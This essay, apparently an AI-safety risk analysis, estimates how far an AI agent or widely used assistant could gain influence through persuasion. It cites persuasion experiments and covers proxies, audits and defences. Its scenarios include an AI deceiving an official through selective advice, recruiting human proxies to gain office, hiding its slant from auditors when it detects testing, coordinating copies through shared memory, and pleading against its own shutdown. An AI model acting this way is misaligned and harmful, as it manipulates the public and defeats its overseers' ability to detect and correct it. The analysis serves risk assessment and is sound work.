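Regular bills are another difficulty, because a supporter has to keep paying them. Suppose, for illustration, that one resident pays for the agent's server and has a 10% chance of losing interest each month. The chance that she is still paying after a year is 0.9¹², or about 28%. With five such residents, each able to cover the whole bill and deciding independently, the chance that at least one remains is about 81%, though in practice a scandal could drive all five away at once. A loyal group is therefore much more useful for a recurring bill, such as a server's, than for a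 one-time expense, such as a leaflet.

Supporters who pay also take risks. Their names may appear on invoices, which investigators can trace as they traced the ones from Madrid. They may face legal trouble if the agent uses their money to break the law. A supporter who holds the card or wallet can also refuse the next request, so an agent that avoids the bank this way has to keep that supporter's trust.

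## How much leverage this could add up to

Multiplying the steps gives a rough idea of what an agent could gain from a public audience or private conversations. The estimates below are illustrations, because several inputs are guesses.

### An audience of 80,000

Suppose an agent has 80,000 followers, about as many as the Iranian accounts reportedly had, and asks them to write to a politician.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
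|---|---|---|---|
| Followers who are real people | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| Real followers who see the message | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Viewers whose minds it changes | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Persuaded viewers who act | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| **People who act** | **0.002** | **1** | **320** |

The first two rows are guesses. The low figure for real followers assumes that most of an account's followers are bots or other accounts in the same network, and the high figure assumes that only a few unrelated bots follow it. A single post might reach 2% or 10% of an account's followers, but reaching half would probably take weeks of repeated posts.

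The high value in the persuasion row, 5%, is generous for people scrolling past a post, since paid readers in experiments moved about 7 points after reading 200 words. The middle value, 1%, is the share of votes that eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. The low value reflects field experiments on election campaigns, whose average effect was about zero.

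The high value for action comes from the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Those participants had just spent about seven minutes on the subject, and signing took only a name and an email address, which is less effort than a letter takes.

The high total is 200,000 times the low one. The share persuaded varies most, by a factor of 50, followed by the share who see the message (25), the share who act (20) and the share who are real (8). But the first two rows together determine reach, which varies by a factor of 200. Platforms could fill in both rows from their own records, which would narrow the estimate more than another persuasion experiment would.

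An agent might also do better by prompting people who already agree with it to act, rather than trying to change minds. In the petition experiments, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who already sympathised with it. If half of the 2,000 viewers in the middle case already agree with the agent, and its message gets one in 100 of that half to write, ten people write instead of one.

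### Three hundred private conversations

Now suppose that the agent has no followers but holds 300 long conversations.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners who are real people | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Partners whose minds it changes | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Persuaded partners who act | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| **People who act** | **0.04** | **0.7** | **12** |

The persuasion row crudely treats points on an opinion scale as percentages of people. The low value is roughly the AI's remaining effect five to ten months after Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human experts. The middle value is the gain that remained after five weeks in Chen and colleagues' study. The high value is close to the immediate shift in votes after the single open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

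In the middle case, the 300 conversations change about 14 minds, and the audience of 80,000 yields 20. The conversations look even better for an easy action like signing a petition, because the petition effects applied to everyone who talked to the AI, including people whose opinions did not change. At those rates, 300 conversations would produce 38 to 59 extra signatures.

The difficulty is getting 300 people to talk. Only about one in 113 people who saw Chen and colleagues' paid invitation talked, so at that rate about 34,000 people would have to see an invitation. An agent that wrote to people individually and gave each a good reason to reply might need far fewer attempts.

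The share of people who act is now the quantity with the widest range. An agent can raise this share by choosing to talk to people whose job is to make the decision, whereas it can't choose who reads a public post.

### Local votes, companies and governments

If the 80,000 followers are spread across the United States, the agent would probably persuade nobody in any one small town, even in the high case, because so few followers would live there. If all the followers lived in one county, the high case would persuade 1,600 people. If they all voted and switched sides, the margin would change by 3,200 votes, enough to decide many local elections. In the middle case, the margin would change by 40 votes.

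A council is a more promising target. Suppose nine councillors favour the quarry by five votes to four, and the agent gets all five supporters to discuss it at length. The agent needs only one of them to switch. If each has an independent 5% chance of switching, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. At 20% each it is 67%, and at 2% it is 10%. Real councillors have party loyalties and also hear from the quarry company, so the lower figures are more believable.

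A small company might well notice 320 emails from customers, but a large one probably would not. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026 even though more than 6,000 accounts had posted under the campaign's hashtag. An agent might do better by persuading the employee who chooses a supplier, if that person can decide alone.

For national policy, 320 letters would be fewer than one per member of the US House of Representatives. Even the high case might not change the result of a very close national election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. About 7% of Americans live in Florida, so the high case would persuade about 110 people there and change the margin by about 220 votes.

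### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

These estimates rest on experiments with existing models, and a more capable system might do much better. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, argues that there is a lot of room for improvement because many persuasion strategies work only when carefully adjusted to the listener, and no human has the data or time to do this. An AI could learn to make these adjustments from millions of conversations and get feedback much faster than earlier propagandists did. He also argues that AI persuasion tools could arrive well before AI with general human-level ability.

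Kokotajlo expects persuasion tools to improve gradually, and defences to improve too. He worries most that people will use these tools to strengthen their own side's beliefs, leaving the world with fewer and more powerful ideologies. He gave a 5% chance that this was a more important problem than AI alignment.

He points out that a tool which made requests 30% more likely to succeed would matter a great deal. But moderate improvements in persuasion mostly help those who already have an audience. In the middle case above, the tool would raise the number of letters from 1 to 1.3, while a movement that can already get 100,000 people to act would gain another 30,000.

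*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gives an evolutionary reason to expect a limit to how persuasive AI can become. People who were easy to manipulate would have done badly throughout human history, so there should be few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to make someone do something important after a short exchange. Decades of effort have produced no reliable way to do this. A reader of another essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, adds that evolution also made humans good at persuading, and therefore expects AI to surpass people at mathematics long before persuasion.

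People may be less able to resist persuasion by AI because they evolved to resist other people, who talk at human speed and get tired. Hackenburg and colleagues' contest showed that AI can be more persuasive than expert humans. None of the 275 human persuaders did reliably better than the AI, and the best one had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with the AI's average of 13.9. Among participants who started out opposed to a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

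But the AI failed to win over about half of its opponents, on issues the debaters had chosen because they seemed easiest to argue. People in the conversations also had to give little more than an opinion. There is plenty of evidence that an AI can shift the average view of a large group. That doesn't mean it can get a particular official to take a step she has good reasons to avoid, and there is hardly any evidence that it can.

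### Time and trust

Barnes thinks the main limit on persuasion today is the amount of personal attention each target gets. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than advertisements do. If people spent hours a day with an AI, it could have that kind of influence without being a brilliant persuader.

Barnes described two forms this could take. An AI companion would have to bond within months with about half of the people it was designed for, and affect their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. An AI assistant would have to earn enough trust through correct everyday advice that about half of its users relied on it over their friends for questions whose answers they could not check, and let it filter their news. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over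 long periods. She gave a 15% chance to an AI that could win the same kind of trust from people warned that it might be lying. She called these numbers "very made-up", and judged the whole threat to be perhaps a tenth as large as that from AI systems seeking power in other ways.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* applies the idea of the trusted assistant to government. In its hypothetical example, a politician's AI has given her excellent advice for years and now falsely claims that a long-serving adviser is undermining her. Her chief of staff's impressions, a think tank's report and letters from constituents all seem to confirm the claim, because AI has influenced each of them. When she asks for the case against it, her AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

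The argument has three premises:

- Officials will rely on AI because it is useful.
- They won't have time to check most of what it tells them.
- Anyone who does check everything will lose ground to rivals who don't.

An AI in this position would need little rhetorical skill. If it ran an office well, people would follow its recommendations because they trusted its competence, as they follow a good doctor's.

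The best reply is that such trust depends on a record of good advice, which each lie puts at risk. The politician, for example, could catch a lie by telephoning her adviser. But an AI that lied only once in a thousand recommendations would risk little, and it could achieve a lot without lying, by emphasising some true facts and leaving out others.

Velez and colleagues' experiment partly bears on this. Participants' trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first month. The hidden persuasion seemed to work better on people who trusted the assistant, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. In a separate earlier test, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant and told it to take a favourable view. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden campaign, and about 60% of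 that shift remained three weeks later. An adviser may therefore have much more influence on questions that people bring to it than on subjects it has to slip into the conversation.

Neither test involved an official with a real decision to make. An official has more at stake than a survey participant and more people to consult, but much less time.

### Human proxies

As long as people hold public office, an AI that has persuaded the public still needs officials to act, for example by voting in a council or signing a ministerial order. National policies often need several officials to agree. If six offices each independently had a 50% chance of approving what an AI wanted, the chance of all six approving would be one in 64.

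*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could get around this by helping ambitious people win office. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained enormous power without superhuman abilities, so the essay concludes that an AI could gain as much through a human proxy. The AI could back many candidates and concentrate on those who make progress. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of 100 proxies had an independent 1% chance of reaching high office, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

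One objection is that these men were lucky. Many others had similar ambitions but failed, and they are less well remembered. The essay argues that Lenin waited years for his opportunity and an AI could wait too, and that dictators have tended to be unusually deliberate in pursuing power. Both points may be right, but 100 proxies would not have independent chances of success, because if a government discovered that an AI was backing one candidate, voters and police would look for the others.

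A proxy who gains power may also stop cooperating. A president who owes his election to an AI commands the people who could switch it off. The essay predicts that AI surveillance will help future dictators control their subordinates, but that would not help an AI control the dictator. The AI would have to remain useful to him, so the argument again depends on him trusting its advice.

There is evidence that some people will work for an AI without pay, but those known so far had little power. A reader of the essay suggests a more modest version, in which a likeable AI attracts a few talented people who would not otherwise trust one another and lets them coordinate through it. Five people with the right skills could achieve a lot. But the same reader noticed that people who fall in love with chatbots are seldom the young engineers and security experts such a group would need.

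The most worrying target in the essay is the head of an AI company. An AI that won over that person could gain access to the company's products and their users without first influencing a nation. The remaining checks would be boards, employees and governments, and they might not realise why the executive had changed course.

### Spreading values openly

An AI can change what people want without hiding or taking over anything. Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, points out that human tastes and customs change all the time. An AI with unusual values could try to shift them by writing essays, making videos or popularising a new slang word. Grace argues that for an AI more powerful than an ordinary person but unable to conquer the world, this would usually be a better strategy than pretending to have normal values while waiting for a chance to seize power.

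She argues from expected value. An AI with a 0.1% chance of controlling everything would get, on average, 0.1% of what it wants. If it could openly shift the world's values by 1% in its favour, it would do ten times better. This suggests that AI systems might scheme less than many researchers fear, but might try to change human values long before they were powerful enough to seize control.

People can respond to an open campaign, though, and a strange cause has to compete with more appealing ones. An AI that wanted everyone to make paperclips would probably lose the argument to almost any human movement. Grace limits her claim to fairly superficial values. Truth Terminal's followers show that an openly artificial account can become popular, but enjoying its jokes required no sacrifice from them.

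Changing people's tastes also gives less leverage than it might seem. A slang word may spread to millions of people without making any of them do a particular thing at a particular time. Over decades, the effect could still be large and hard to undo, because people seldom want to give up values they have adopted.

### Competition and adaptation

A persuasive AI would rarely be the only voice on a subject, and two equally persuasive AIs arguing opposite sides might roughly cancel each other out. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a debate with a friend who believed that the market for power is mostly efficient. In this view, if there were an easy way to gain influence, others would already be using it, and people would have adjusted to it.

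This works best for issues that many people care about. Perhaps nobody will bother to send an AI to argue for the quarry. Rivals also can't answer a private conversation they don't know about. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone could use the best models, the companies supplying them could still favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue. In that case, competition would limit the users of persuasive AI more than its makers.

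People's attention is also limited. A busy resident might have half an hour a day for local politics, and ten persuasive agents would have to share it. An AI companion or assistant avoids some of this competition because the resident also uses it during the rest of the day.

Orchinik and Rand (2026) report in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a brief lesson about AI gives people some protection. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them to change their minds, and describes penalties for trying to persuade people and for using AI to do it. But the participants only imagined these messages, and resisting a real one is harder. Labeling messages as AI-generated has also not made them less persuasive.

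People also have to notice an attempt to persuade them before they can resist it. In experiments with 2,012 participants, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI models steered shoppers towards sponsored products, mostly without their knowledge. Disclosures like those online shops already use did not seem to be enough to reveal the steering. The shoppers may have been paying little attention, because choosing between similar products matters less to people than choosing a government.

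If people do adapt, they may overdo it. Kokotajlo quotes a suggestion that people who can't trust arguments will ignore them and judge a speaker by whether he seems to belong to their group. That would protect them from a clever AI, but it would also lead them to ignore a correct warning from an expert they don't know.

Defenders could use AI to look for coordinated accounts, check claims or warn people about manipulation. This helps most with public material, because a second AI can expose a lie told in a private conversation only if it sees the conversation and has a reason to report the lie. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns that different AIs might cooperate. Even if they disagreed openly, an official might dismiss the dispute as an ordinary mistake or believe whichever AI she already preferred.

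Together, the objections are fairly strong against an unknown agent trying to win over a nation. They are much weaker against an AI that people already consult, because it has their attention, seldom faces a rival in the same conversation and does not look like a campaigner.

### An assistant with a billion users

An assistant that reaches a billion people through its maker's product starts with the first three of the six steps complete. It needs no fake accounts, followers or advertising budget. Platform moderation and payment checks don't apply to it, because the company has already paid for the computing and the users came on their own.

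A hidden aim could enter such an assistant in at least three ways. The company could add it deliberately, an employee or intruder could change the instructions or training data, or the model could acquire it by accident during training. Barnes also worries that if a company trains its models on customers' approval, the models will tend to tell people what they want to hear and so entrench the beliefs they already have, even though nobody intends this.

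A clumsy attempt at persuasion is easy to spot. In May 2025, users quickly noticed when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A subtler assistant would wait for people to raise politics, which they rarely do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

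Suppose 100 million Americans each have ten conversations with an assistant in the week before an election, and the same rates apply. Users would ask how to vote in about 100,000 of those conversations. If the assistant changed one vote in 20 of them, it would shift 5,000 votes. If it also changed one in 100 across the roughly five million other conversations about the election, it would shift some 50,000 more. The total could be lower, because one person may have several of these conversations and people who discuss politics with a chatbot may have firmer opinions than most. Even a tenth of the total would far exceed the number of votes that could be shifted through the audience of 80,000 in all but the high case.

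The assistant could also influence decisions about itself. Barnes imagines companies using companion bots to turn the public against a regulation by making users feel sorry for a companion that is "afraid" of being modified or shut down. The campaign for GPT-4o suggests that some users would respond to such an appeal.

The main check on such an assistant is its maker, which can test the model before release, restrict who may change its instructions, monitor its answers and replace it. Other companies and the public depend on the maker to do this. If the maker itself wants to influence people, outsiders need a check of their own.

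Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits. Hidden persuasion has to appear in what the assistant writes, so auditors can regularly ask it the same questions and look for changes in its answers. Velez and colleagues' own assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one example, but would still have to recognise it as part of a pattern.

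Audits are much less likely to catch an assistant that targets only a few people. If it slanted its advice in one conversation in a million, an auditor would need to check about three million conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A model that could tell when it was being tested might not slant its advice during an audit. To catch it, somebody would have to examine the advice that officials actually received, which raises problems of privacy and secrecy.

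Governments can reduce this risk by using more than one company's model for important decisions and by keeping staff who can do the work without AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also recommends against giving an AI used across a government a large shared memory, because the AI's many copies could use that memory to coordinate. Without it, the AI would be less useful, since an office would have to repeat information that another had already provided.

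Customers can leave if they find out that an AI is influencing them, but leaving would be hard for a person whose assistant manages her calendar, correspondence and news. She might also ask the assistant whether to leave, which would let it influence her decision.
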